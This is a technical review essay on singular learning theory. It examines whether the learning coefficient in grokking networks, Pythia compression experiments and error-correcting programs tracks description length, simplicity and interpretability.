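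The ordering may also depend on the memorising and generalising models sharing an architecture. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, mentions an exception from a sine-wave task, but gives no figures for it. A wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower estimated learning coefficient than a linear model that generalised using Fourier features.

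### Four circuits or seven

At p = 53, the largest prime that Panickssery and Vaintrob tried, networks from different runs learned between four and seven frequency circuits. The learning coefficient estimates for all these networks were within about 10% of each other.

They explain this with an idealised loss. Suppose one working circuit is enough for a nearly perfect loss. The weights for which a given circuit works form a flat subspace, and the idealised loss is the product of the squared distances to all these subspaces. It is zero whenever at least one circuit works, just as w1²w2² is zero whenever w1 or w2 is zero.

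If each circuit fixes D directions in weight space, and different circuits fix different directions, then a single factor has λ = D/2, and so does the product of any number of factors. Extra circuits only raise the multiplicity m, which equals the number of circuits. Under these assumptions, the number of circuits in a network cannot be determined from λ alone.

If the network needs two working circuits, as the doubled slope suggests, the idealised loss for c circuits is instead a sum of products, each of which leaves out one circuit. When all c distances are below r, each product is below r^(2(c−1)), and the volume of such weights is proportional to r^(cD). No other way of reaching a low loss gives more volume, so λ = (D/2) · c/(c − 1).

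That factor is 4/3 for four circuits and 7/6 for seven. Under the idealised loss, λ therefore falls by about an eighth between four and seven circuits. This is close to the observed spread, but the idealised loss doesn't produce the doubled slope. Panickssery and Vaintrob state that λ at the crossing point equals its value on each branch. This is correct when one circuit suffices but not when the network needs two.

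They also warn that a real network with several circuits has a much better loss than the idealised product implies. They expect λ to be independent of the number of circuits only in an intermediate range of training settings. The main setting is the strength of regularisation, which controls how large the circuits grow. They expect λ to increase in proportion to the number of circuits when strong regularisation keeps the circuits small, and the estimate to break down when weak regularisation lets them grow large. They derive these predictions from a simple statistical model and report no experiment that varies the regularisation.

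Learning coefficient estimates may also be less reliable for primes above 50. Training reached a worse final loss for those primes, and Panickssery and Vaintrob found the estimates noisier when the loss was further from zero.

### Relabelling the numbers

Doubling every number modulo 59 changed the network's frequencies but left λ unchanged, and we can show without measurements that the same holds for other multipliers and primes. Given a network trained on arithmetic modulo a prime p and a multiplier k between 2 and p − 1, we can build a new network by giving each number a the embedding that the old network had for ka (mod p), and each answer c the output weights it had for kc (mod p).

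On input (a, b), the new network computes what the old one computed on (ka, kb). Its logit for the correct answer, a + b, is the old network's logit for k(a + b) = ka + kb, which is the correct answer for (ka, kb). The new network's loss on (a, b) therefore equals the old network's loss on (ka, kb). Since p is prime, multiplying by k sends different numbers to different numbers, so as (a, b) runs through the whole table, (ka, kb) does too, and the average loss is the same.

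This argument works for any weights, trained or not. Relabelling permutes the coordinates of weight space, so it preserves volumes and distances. It maps the low-loss region around the old solution onto the one around the new solution. The two solutions therefore have the same V(ε) for every ε, and so the same λ, m and constant c. A sampled estimate also has the same distribution for both networks if the sampler applies the same noise level, and the same strength of pull toward the solution, to every weight.

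The circuits' frequencies do change. With p = 53 and k = 5, frequencies 3, 10 and 21 become 15, 50 and 52. The last two are the same as frequencies 3 and 1, because frequencies f and 53 − f trace the same circle in opposite directions.

The proof applies only to the full table, because relabelling a training set that covers part of the table usually gives a different training set. Relabelling also multiplies every frequency by the same k, so it can turn any single frequency into any other but cannot turn the set {1, 2} into {1, 3} when p = 53. There are 14,950 ways to choose four of the 26 frequencies, and relabelling connects at most 26 of these sets with each other, so they form at least 575 separate families. The proof doesn't rule out different values of λ for different families.

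The relabelled network uses different circuits, but this is weak evidence of a different algorithm, because it goes through the same steps as the old network with the numbers renamed. Multiplying the angle by k translates one circuit's state into the other's, and this maps the p points on the circle one-to-one. Going from four circuits to seven is also weak evidence, since the extra circuits repeat the same kind of computation at other frequencies. Neither case is an example of two networks that have equal λ but combine a and b in different ways.

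### A formula that depends only on width and modulus

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, another version of their paper on basin selection, derive λ for networks of squaring units. Their network is a large version of the multiplying network. It has 2p inputs, which mark the values of a and b, K hidden units that square their weighted sums, and p outputs that combine the squares. The loss is squared error. For a generic solution, with K not too large, they obtain

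λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Each unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Rescaling them against each other leaves the network's function unchanged, which accounts for one direction per unit. The other 3p − 1 directions change the function, and if these changes are independent across all units, λ is half the total number of such directions. "Generic" excludes coincidences such as unused units or squares that are combinations of other squares.

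The formula depends only on the width and the modulus, not on how the units work together. All generic solutions of the same width have the same learning coefficient, by the same full-rank argument that applied to the multiplying network.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896. Cullen and colleagues also analyse an early, memorising stage of training, which they model by freezing random incoming weights and training only the output weights. They derive a range from p(2p − 1)/2 to pK/2, which here is 2,782.5 to 27,136. With these inputs the upper end applies, because enough random squaring units can produce any table of p² values, and the network's 1,024 units are fewer than p² = 2,809.

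These λ values come from models with different numbers of free weights, 54,272 in the frozen model and 162,816 in the full network. The value for the frozen model is in effect a restricted learning coefficient. The values therefore don't show that the generalising solution has about three times the λ of the memorising one, or that a Bayesian learner should prefer to memorise. A fair comparison would need λ at the memorising solution with all the weights free.

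The value 80,896 is also too large for the modular-addition table. The table has 2,809 pairs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 numbers. Small weight changes can move at most that many numbers independently, so a λ that comes from counting these independent changes is at most half of that, 74,438.5. On a training set with 40% of the pairs, the limit is about 29,800.

The formula gives too large a value because it counts every change to a quadratic function of the 106 inputs, and some of these changes make no difference on the table. For example, the product of the input for a = 3 and the input for a = 5 is always zero, since a has only one value at a time. Each unit also has another free direction, because adding a constant to all its weights for a and subtracting it from all its weights for b leaves every sum unchanged. So even in a narrow network, 3p − 1 should be 3p − 2.

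Trained networks may also be far from generic. In the first-layer neurons that McCracken and colleagues studied, each weighted sum is nearly one wave in a plus one wave in b. If this were exactly true of each squaring unit, the incoming weights of the units with the same frequency would lie in a four-dimensional space, and at most ten of their squares could be linearly independent. With 26 frequencies, there would be at most 260 independent squares, far fewer than 1,024 units. If the two waves in each unit also had equal phases, as in the disc, the limit per frequency would fall from ten to three. The coincidences that make the formula fail could therefore depend on how a network represents its inputs, so λ might differ between the disc and the torus.

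Cullen and colleagues present the formula as a reference value. They say trained networks may violate its assumptions and have a lower λ.

### Estimates during training

Cullen and colleagues also estimated λ throughout training, with p = 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds. After the networks fitted the training data, the average estimate rose to a peak and then declined. During the decline, accuracy on unseen pairs increased sharply, although training accuracy hardly changed. The estimates used only the training data.

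For comparison, Cullen and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions. It followed a similar path to the estimate of λ until the networks had generalised, then began to rise while the estimate of λ kept falling until it levelled off. They interpret this as a solution that constrains fewer directions, but more tightly. Higher learning rates went with lower peaks in the estimate of λ and shorter delays before generalisation.

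Panickssery and Vaintrob had seen a similar pattern at 25 checkpoints of a training run. A network in the middle of training is usually not at a minimum, so there is no exact λ for the estimate to approach. They had to keep the sampler from moving towards lower loss, and they describe the result as an ad hoc measure of complexity. *When does the local learning coefficient track circuit*, a more sceptical forum post, tests estimates across checkpoints and rejects the strongest claims that λ alone can track the formation of circuits.

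A fall in λ during grokking is consistent with a change from memorising to generalising, but it doesn't identify which generalising solution the network has found. The average over 100 seeds also cannot show whether λ levelled off at different values in seeds with different circuits.

The studies also disagree about width, although both find that λ grows linearly with p. Cullen and colleagues report that the final estimate increases in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width generalise. They conclude that a wide network isn't just a narrow one with redundant units. Panickssery and Vaintrob found only slightly higher estimates for networks more than three times as large.

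The loss function could explain the difference. Squared error sets a target for every output, so a wide network may need all its units to fit the targets precisely. With cross-entropy, the output for the correct answer only needs to be much larger than the others, which allows more redundancy. However, the two sets of networks also differ in activation functions, training data and sampler settings, and neither study varied these factors one at a time.

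### How far the estimates can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues estimated λ repeatedly for one trained model, changing only the sampler's step size and the strength γ of the pull towards the solution. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude.

The formula for a quadratic direction's contribution, ½·nβh/(nβh + γ), shows how this can happen. With nβ = 30 and a curvature h of 0.001, a direction contributes 0.375 when γ = 0.01 but only 0.003 when γ = 5. If all 162,816 weights of the network had this curvature, the estimate would be about 61,000 with γ = 0.01 and 490 with γ = 5, although the exact λ would be the same.

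The temperature also affects the estimate, which is nβ times the average rise in loss. At nβ = 30, the setting Cullen and colleagues used, a value of 80,896 would require an average rise of about 2,700. A network that outputs zero for everything has a squared error of only 1 per example. The sampler therefore cannot measure the exact λ of such a large network at this setting. Cullen and colleagues accept that the absolute values are hard to compare with theory, so they keep the settings fixed and compare estimates only with each other.

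Fixed settings help only if the error is the same for both networks. Lakkapragada's results show why it may not be. When one experiment fitted polynomials of increasing degree, the estimates fell below the expected value of about half the degree. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes the model singular. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, and two of degree below 500 can't agree on all 500 data points either.

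The sampler is a likelier cause. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the term x²⁰ is so small that the curvature for its coefficient is on the order of 10⁻¹⁴. This coefficient contributes 1/2 to the exact λ but almost nothing to the estimate.

A second experiment used two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, for which λ = 100r − 0.5r². Lakkapragada fitted a curve to the estimates with the terms 87.3r − 0.429r², so the two coefficients were about 13% and 14% too small. This error is larger than the 10% spread among the networks with four to seven circuits. If two kinds of network have differently curved losses, such an error could hide a real difference in λ or create a false one.

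### The missing comparison

In one case, theory already gives a tie between two ways of representing the inputs. Consider a very wide network of squaring units in which every unit has the same weights for a and b. Its squares have the form (h(a) + h(b))², so no unit records which number came first. For each answer, the output weights can then produce any function of the form

S(a, a) + S(b, b) + 2S(a, b)

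where S is a symmetric table. Let T(x) be 1 if x is the answer in question and 0 otherwise. Choosing S(a, b) = ½T(a + b) − ⅛T(2a) − ⅛T(2b) makes the output exactly T(a + b), so this network solves addition with zero loss. Other solutions of the same width keep the two inputs apart.

If we add enough units in pairs that cancel, small weight changes can move all p³ outputs independently at either kind of solution, so both have λ = p³/2. Only one of the two solutions has a first layer that records the order of the inputs, which is also how the disc and the torus differ.

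Trained networks are narrower and less generic, so answering the question for them requires an experiment. Comparing the usual examples would not answer it, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found discs and tori mostly in different architectures.

A better experiment would use one architecture, an MLP with concatenated inputs, for both groups. The torus group would start from ordinary random weights, and the disc group from weights that are equal for the two inputs. Because a + b = b + a, gradient descent on the full table would preserve this equality even if the solution were unstable. The researcher therefore has to disturb the weights slightly and continue training. If the network moves away from the disc, the disc isn't a minimum and the comparison fails for that architecture.

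Both groups should train on the full table with p = 53, using squared error so that a minimum can exist at finite weights. Weight decay has to be off at the end of training because the sampler uses the loss without it. The final losses should agree to within about 0.0001. With 2,809 examples, a gap of that size changes the log odds between two solutions by about 0.3, while a difference of 1 in λ changes them by 7.9. The groups should also have similar numbers of frequency circuits.

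Suitable sampler settings depend on λ. If λ is around 424, the value of 8p at p = 53, then nβ = 40,000 keeps the average rise in loss near 0.01, which is small compared with the loss of a network that has failed. A result is acceptable only if it holds when the estimates are repeated with nβ and γ each ten times larger and ten times smaller.

The chains must also be long enough. Cullen and colleagues ran three chains of 700 steps for each estimate, with a step size of 0.0001 and γ = 5. At those settings, a chain takes about 1,000 steps to spread out along a direction in which the pull and the loss are equally strong. It would be safer to start with ten chains per network and extend them until the estimate stops changing.

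The number of networks needed depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to rule out. Suppose estimates within a group have a standard deviation of 4%, which would fit five runs within about 10% of each other. The table shows roughly how many networks each group needs for a 90% chance of confirming equality within a given margin, if the true averages are equal and the error rate is 5%. The last column gives the odds still possible, in a posterior over the full table, if the averages differ by the full margin.

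| Margin | Difference in λ, if λ is 424 | Networks per group | Odds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 15 | 10⁷³ to 1 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 90 | 10²⁹ to 1 |
| 0.25% | 1.1 | 5,500 | 4,500 to 1 |

An experiment with 15 networks per group could show that λ is a poor practical test for telling the disc from the torus, but not that Bayesian learning favors neither, because small percentage differences in a large λ change the posterior enormously. Some training runs may also fail to produce usable networks. When Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the table for p = 53, only 168 grokked, and the whole project took more than seven days of computing on ordinary processors.

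Averaging over more networks reduces random error but not the sampler's bias. That bias can be measured by rescaling some units of a trained ReLU network, which changes the curvature but not the exact λ, so any shift in the average estimate is an error. If rescaling to the weight sizes typical of the other group moves the estimate by 8%, then an 8% gap between the disc and the torus is no evidence that their λ values differ. Likewise, the λ values could differ by as much as 8% even if the estimates were equal. Testing the sampler on linear networks whose known λ values are a few per cent apart would show whether it can detect a real difference of that size.

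A similar design could compare Clock-like and Pizza-like transformers. Near the boundary that Zhong and colleagues found, networks with the same width and attention rate may end up on either side depending on the random seed, which would give two groups with identical architectures. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that only Pizza logits have a factor that depends on a − b, so the logits can be used to sort the networks. But the re-analysis by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a difference of degree, so it would be better to measure how strongly each network's logits depend on a − b and plot the estimate of λ against the result than to sort the networks into two classes.

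## Does a low learning coefficient mean a short description?

In modular addition, networks that learned the rule had lower estimates of λ than networks that memorised a table, and the rule is also shorter to state than the table. A low λ implies a short description in a code based on the network's architecture, but its connection with program length is much weaker. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit a model, or data with the model's help, under an agreed code. Program length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal machine produce a given output.

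### A code based on volume

Suppose a sender wants to transmit n examples drawn from a distribution q. If the sender and receiver share a distribution p, they can use a code that uses about −log₂ p(x) bits for each example x, so likely examples take fewer bits. The sender can therefore save bits with a two-part code, which first specifies a good p and then encodes the data using the code for p. The redundancy of a two-part code is the number of bits it uses beyond what the data would need if both sides already knew q.

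Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that there is a two-part code with redundancy

λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a term that stays bounded

The sender and receiver agree on a network architecture and construct the code as follows:

1. They choose a tolerance ε and a finite list of distributions, such that everything the network can express lies within ε of some entry on the list. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra cost per example of using the wrong distribution's code.
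2. They give each entry a code word according to its share of weight space, which is the fraction of weight settings that come within ε of it. An entry with a share of 1/8 gets 3 bits, and one with a share of 1/1,024 gets 10 bits.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, sends the code word of the nearest entry, and then sends the data in that entry's code.

The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. The extra length needed to encode n examples then stays bounded, and a finer list would lengthen the code words without shortening the encoded data much. By the volume law, the share of weight space at ε = 1/n is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). The length of the code word is minus the logarithm of this share, which gives the formula above.

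The same terms follow the loss in the free energy, so a Bayesian learner that favors low λ is favoring short code words. In the multiplying network, λ is 3/2. With about a million examples (n = 2²⁰), log₂ n is 20, so the leading term is 30 bits. For a regular model with nine weights, it would be 90 bits.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent, that the network can express q exactly, and that no outcome has a probability below some fixed positive bound. The first two assumptions don't hold for language models trained on real text, so the theorem can guide what we expect of these models but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

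### Compressing the Pythia models

Engineers compress networks by simpler methods, such as quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. Urdshals and colleagues connect quantisation to λ with an argument they describe as less formal than the theorem.

If a network has d weights and the spacing is h, each rounded setting represents a cell with volume h^d. Rounding keeps the loss within ε of its minimum if the cell fits inside the region of weights with such a low loss. Urdshals and colleagues replace this condition with a weaker one, that the cell's volume is no larger than the region's. The volume law then implies that the number of bits per weight is about

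(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

The weaker condition can allow cells that are far too large. For the loss w1² on the square from −1 to 1, with w2 free and ε = 10⁻⁸, the region has an area of 0.0004, so the condition allows cells with sides of 0.02. But the region is only 0.0002 wide along w1. A uniform grid uses the same spacing for both weights, so it can't save bits by using a wider spacing for w2.

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same text in the same order. Urdshals and colleagues took checkpoints (saved copies) of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from between 2,000 and 90,000 steps into training. For each checkpoint, they estimated λ and found the smallest number of quantisation intervals that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. An increase of 0.5 is substantial, since it multiplies the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens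 its prediction is spread over, by 1.65.

Checkpoints with higher estimates of λ needed more intervals. Over long stretches of training the relation was nearly linear, with a straight line accounting for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). Other loss thresholds gave curves of similar shape.

The other methods of compression agreed less closely:

- **Factorisation** replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. Checkpoints with higher estimates mostly had to keep more parameters, but for the largest model the curve flattened late in training.
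- **Random noise** in proportion to each weight did more damage at higher estimates, as expected. Noise of the same size for every weight gave a more complicated picture, probably because the weights changed in size during training.
- **Pruning** of attention heads gave curves too irregular for a comparison with λ.

Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fitted lines, so the fit of 0.98 applies only to the rest. Both quantities also tend to rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The plots of intervals against training steps look much like the plots of intervals against λ.

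The straight lines also don't quite match the formula, which makes the number of bits proportional to λ and so predicts that the number of intervals grows exponentially with λ. An exponential curve can look straight over a short range. But λ is at most d/2, so with ε = 0.5 the formula allows at most half a bit per weight, and distinguishing even two values takes a full bit. The formula omits constants and is meant for small ε, so an experiment with such a large tolerance can't test it closely.

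Ordinary curvature may explain part of the correlation. With the sampler's settings of nβ = 30 and a pull of γ = 300, a direction with curvature 1 contributes about 0.045 to the estimate instead of 1/2. If most curvatures are well below 10, the estimate is roughly proportional to their sum. The expected damage from rounding is also proportional to that sum if the rounding errors are independent. A correlation that arose this way would be little evidence of a link with degeneracy. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the sampler also rescaled its steps for each weight and ran for at most 200 steps per chain. It also doesn't explain the straight lines, because with a fixed range of weights it implies that the number of intervals grows with the square root of the estimate.

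Urdshals and colleagues present the results as an independent check on estimates of λ for models too large for λ to be computed exactly. The results are encouraging, since a meaningless estimate would be unlikely to follow compressibility so closely across several sizes of model. But the checkpoints differ in loss and in function, so the experiment doesn't compare two networks that compute the same function with different values of λ.

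### What the code leaves out

A code word in the theorem identifies a distribution but does not specify how the network computes it. Solutions A and B of the multiplying network give the same predictions, so they have the same code word.

Two solutions that produce the same distribution share a code word even if their λ values differ, because the λ in the theorem is the smallest value among all the solutions that produce that distribution. For example, the two ways to switch off a squaring unit have λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4, but the code uses 1/4 for both. A trained network with a high λ may therefore compute a function that has a short code word, because another solution in the same architecture has a lower λ.

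The code also depends on the architecture, which doesn't count towards the length because the sender and receiver already have it. Suppose a network contains a fixed table T of a million random bits and has a single trainable weight w, with output w·T(x). Its loss is quadratic in w, so λ = 1/2 and the code word takes about 10 bits at n = 2²⁰. A program that computes the same function without the network has to contain the table, and almost every such table takes about a million bits to describe.

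Conversely, a model with a high learning coefficient can have a short description. Consider a linear model that multiplies each of 200 independent inputs by its own weight and adds the results. It is regular, so λ = 100. If every weight is exactly 1/2, the model computes half the sum of its inputs. In Python, "sum(x)/2" does this in 8 characters, or 64 bits. At n = 2²⁰ the code word takes about 2,000 bits, because it uses 10 bits for each weight even though all the weights are the same.

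With n = 2⁴⁰, the code word would take about 4,000 bits. It grows with n because a small error in the weights adds more to the total loss when there are more examples, so the sender has to specify the weights more precisely. The program can specify "one half" exactly, so its length stays the same.

The sender and receiver could improve on the volume code by reserving a short code word for the case in which every weight is 1/2, which would make every other message one bit longer. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, but particular functions may have much shorter ones.

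For addition modulo 53, the estimates by Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that λ is about 424, which would give a code word of about 8,500 bits at n = 2²⁰. Listing all 2,809 answers takes about 16,100 bits, and the expression "(a+b)%53" takes 64 bits. At n = 2⁴⁰, the code word would be longer than the list of answers.

Finally, solutions whose volumes shrink at the same rate can still have code words of quite different lengths. The lengths also depend on a bounded term that the formula does not spell out, and this term can be large for realistic amounts of data. If one solution has a hundred times the curvature of another in every direction that affects the loss, its code word needs 3.3 more bits per direction. With λ = 100 and 200 such directions, the difference is about 660 bits, a third of the leading term at n = 2²⁰.

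### Programs that correct their own errors

Murfet (2024) warned against treating λ as a description length a year before the theorem, which he co-authored. In *Simple versus Short*, he argues that λ is also lower for programs that tolerate errors while they run.

Suppose the noisy Turing machine can misread only one entry of a program's rule table, in only one way, and does so with probability p each time it reads that entry. If a single misread can cause a wrong answer, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to p for small p. The loss is proportional to the square of that probability, so it behaves like p² and the learning coefficient λ is 1/2.

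Now suppose that the program still gives the right answer after any s misreads. A wrong answer requires at least s + 1 of them, so its probability is at most a constant times p^(s+1). The loss is then at most a constant times p^(2(s+1)). A loss of p^k in one variable has λ = 1/k, so

λ ≤ 1/(2(s+1))

For example, if a program reads the entry three times and takes a majority vote, the answer is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The loss is about 9p⁴ and λ = 1/4. The loss stays below 10⁻⁸ only if p is below 0.0001 without the vote, or below about 0.006 with it. The program with the vote therefore fills more volume.

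*Simple versus Short* gives a weaker bound, 1/(s + 2). Its proof expands the probability of a wrong answer in powers of p and squares it, so every term in the square has a product of two coefficients. The proof uses only the fact that at least one of the two is zero when the total power is at most s + 1, which makes the lowest power with a nonzero term at least s + 2. But a term is nonzero only if both coefficients are, and each needs a power of at least s + 1 because the program corrects up to s errors. The lowest power is therefore at least 2(s + 1).

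| Misreads corrected (s) | Bound in *Simple versus Short* | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/8 |

Murfet and Troiani prove the sharper bound in the revised version of their paper and extend it to several kinds of misread. If k kinds can occur and the program corrects any s errors among them, then λ ≤ k/(2(s+1)).

They also add a condition missing from the 2024 argument. If every entry can be misread, no program can correct every single error, because an error in the last write of the state comes too late to correct. The bound therefore applies only when errors are confined to chosen entries, so it is a bound on a restricted learning coefficient. The λ of the whole program may not fall by the same amount, because the entries that carry out the correction can also fail.

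Two programs of equal length can still differ in λ under these restrictions. Both machines that detect an A have six rules, but with stored readings and suitable data, the one that checks the symbol again has half the λ of the other.

A longer program can have a lower λ than a shorter one. Suppose a program has 20 entries that each contribute 1/2 to λ, for a total of 10. Adding a majority vote that protects them all reduces their total to 5, as long as errors in different entries affect different inputs. If the vote needs four more entries, which are unprotected, they add 2. The program then has 24 entries and λ = 7.

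Short programs, which use few entries in their table, have a low λ in this setting. Errors in the unused entries can't cause a wrong answer unless a used entry is misread too, so λ is at most half the number of ways to misread the used entries. But a program that uses many entries could also have a low λ if it corrects its errors.

Nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction in this way. *Simple versus Short* suggests backup heads as a possible example. These are attention heads in transformers that take over when another head stops working.

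### Skalse's polynomials

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, had objected more broadly that nothing in the mathematics makes solutions with low λ simple in the ordinary sense. His example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ1 + θ2θ3·x + θ4θ5θ6·x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10·x³ + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15·x⁴

He gave the learner a single data point, x = 1 with the target 1, which the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit. He argued that a complex solution has more directions in weight space that leave the function unchanged than the simplest solution does, so the learner would prefer the complex one. In the comments on the post, Murfet restated this as the claim that the zero function could have a higher λ than x², and Skalse agreed with the restatement.

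The polynomial model doesn't have this property. Every polynomial in it has λ = 5/2, provided the inputs are varied enough to determine all five coefficients. The loss then behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient, and each contributes 1/2 to λ. When a coefficient should be nonzero, changing any of its weights affects it to first order, which gives 1/2. When it should be zero, its error is a product of weights, and the square of that product also gives 1/2, as in the loss w1²w2².

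Only the multiplicity m differs. It is 11 for the zero function, 9 for x² and 7 for x⁴. A higher multiplicity means more volume, so the model has a slight bias towards the zero function. If the only input is x = 1, as in the original example, m is the same too, because changing θ1 always changes the output to first order. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every solution.

A smaller model, with one weight u, gives the example Skalse wanted. It computes (1 − u²)·x², which is x² when u = 0 and zero when u is 1 or −1. If the target is x², the error in the coefficient of x² near u = 0 is u², so the loss is proportional to u⁴ and λ = 1/4. If the target is zero, the error near u = 1 is approximately proportional to u − 1, so the loss is approximately proportional to (u − 1)² and λ = 1/2. In this model, the zero function has the shorter program but the higher λ.

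The difference affects what the model learns. If all values of u between −1.5 and 1.5 are equally likely at the start, the coefficient is within 0.01 of 1 over a total width of 0.2 in u, but within 0.01 of zero over a width of only 0.02. The model is therefore ten times as likely to start near x² as near the other function. Data at x = 0, where the two functions agree, would never change this ratio.

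Murfet accepted that some model of this kind must exist. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to represent a distribution with the weights of a particular model, and was never meant to measure the complexity of the distribution itself. He considers λ and program length related but different. As he describes them, program length measures how much information it takes to specify a machine from nothing, while λ measures how much it takes to refine weights that are already nearly right.

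He also said that singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, because the model's expected error on new data depends on λ and a related quantity instead of the parameter count. But he said the theory doesn't explain why neural networks in particular have low values of these quantities on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

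Skalse is right that a low λ doesn't imply a simple function without further assumptions about the model, although his example doesn't show it. Murfet defends λ as a measure of complexity within a model, but no longer claims that it measures simplicity across models. Both expect low λ and simplicity to be related in real neural networks. Skalse called a correlation almost certain, but neither offered a proof or a measurement.

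Skalse prefers the explanation that random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short programs. If so, the link between volume and program length comes from the network's architecture. He argues that λ is then unnecessary for explaining generalisation, although he expects it to help explain sudden changes during training.

### Counting programs

Program length can also be described in terms of volume. Solomonoff's prior, a standard way of favouring simple hypotheses, gives a k-bit program a weight of 2^(−k). Bushnaq points out in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* that a uniform prior over programs of a fixed size has nearly the same effect.

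Suppose that every program has N bits, and that a marker of g bits makes the machine ignore the rest. A function that needs k bits leaves N − k − g bits that can take any values. At least 2^(N−k−g) of the 2^N programs therefore implement the function, a share of at least 2^(−k−g). Each additional bit needed halves this share, although the prior contains no explicit penalty for length. Bushnaq sees the same mechanism in neural networks, where weights that don't matter correspond to the ignored bits.

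On this analogy, λ log₂ n corresponds to the number of bits that matter. But the analogy covers all the programs for a function, whereas program length depends only on the shortest. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function can also be simple by having many codes, and that a good measure should count them all. A self-correcting program has a low λ because many noisy versions of it still work.

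For a universal machine, the two ways of counting nearly agree. By the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory, the total weight of all the programs for an output string is 2^(−K), up to a constant factor, where K is the string's program length. An output with a large total weight must therefore have at least one short program. A network of fixed size isn't a universal machine, so the theorem doesn't apply. This is why the function with the longer program can have more volume in the model (1 − u²)·x².

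An ordinary program can use the volume code to approximate q, if it can compute the volumes accurately enough. The program contains the architecture, the procedure for constructing the list, and one code word, from which it recovers a distribution within about 1/n of q. The shortest program for such an approximation therefore needs at most about λ log₂ n bits, plus a fixed number for the architecture, the procedure and the bounded term in the theorem.

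A low λ thus guarantees a short program for a close approximation if the fixed part is also short, which it isn't in the network with the random table. A short program doesn't guarantee a low λ, even for simple architectures, as the model with 200 equal weights shows.

No algorithm can compute program length in general, so Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, used a substitute to follow a 48-layer transformer as it learned arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four bins by size and divided the resulting grids into 4 × 4 blocks. For each distinct block, they added an estimate of its program length and the logarithm of the number of times it occurred. The estimates come from running a very large number of small Turing machines and counting how often each pattern appears, since patterns that many machines produce tend to have short programs.

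The total stayed high for roughly the first 1,000 steps, while the network memorised its training data. It fell sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, as the network began to generalise, and was lowest at 100,000. By then the weights had formed visible bands, and skipping the attention heads in the middle layers hardly affected accuracy. The drop in the total resembles the fall in estimates of λ that Cullen and colleagues found during grokking in much smaller networks.

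The substitute, the compressed size of the weights, depends on how the weights are arranged, so it can change while the function stays the same. For example, reordering the hidden neurons moves weights into different blocks, which can change the total but leaves λ unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also didn't estimate λ for the transformer. They analysed λ in a separate model designed to make it calculable, so their results don't show whether λ and the compressed size fall together in the same network.

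## Does a low learning coefficient mean an algorithm people can read?

Even where a low λ implies a short description, people may not be able to follow the algorithm. A compressed file, for example, is short but unreadable to people. Legibility therefore has to be tested separately.

A network is legible if it has few parts, if the parts do separate jobs, and if a short explanation predicts what happens when someone changes its internal states. A network can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Interchange interventions test the explanation. To test whether parts do separate jobs, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, borrow the double dissociation standard from neuroscience. Disabling one part must harm one task and spare another, and disabling a second part must do the reverse.

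### The modularity argument

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues make the main argument for a link between λ and legibility in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that modular networks tend to have a lower λ. They measure loss as the mean squared difference from the trained network's own outputs, so that only changes in the network's behaviour affect the loss.

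Suppose a network consists of two modules that share no inputs, weights or outputs. Its loss is the sum of the modules' losses, L1 + L2. The sum is below ε only if both losses are below ε, and it is certainly below ε if both are below ε/2. Because the modules share no weights, the volume that satisfies both conditions is the product of two separate volumes:

V1(ε/2)·V2(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V1(ε)·V2(ε)

Both bounds shrink like ε^(λ1+λ2), up to logarithmic factors, so λ = λ1 + λ2. Every free direction in one module stays free whatever the other module's parameters are.

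If the second module reads an intermediate quantity from the first, some of that freedom can disappear. For example, let the first module output a·b·x1 and the second output c·x2, with all three weights equal to 1. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is (ab − 1)² + (c − 1)². Raising a while lowering b to keep ab = 1 leaves the loss unchanged, so λ = 1. Now let the second module also read a·x1 through a connection of fixed strength k. This adds k²(a − 1)² to the loss, so a and b can no longer change without raising it, and λ = 3/2.

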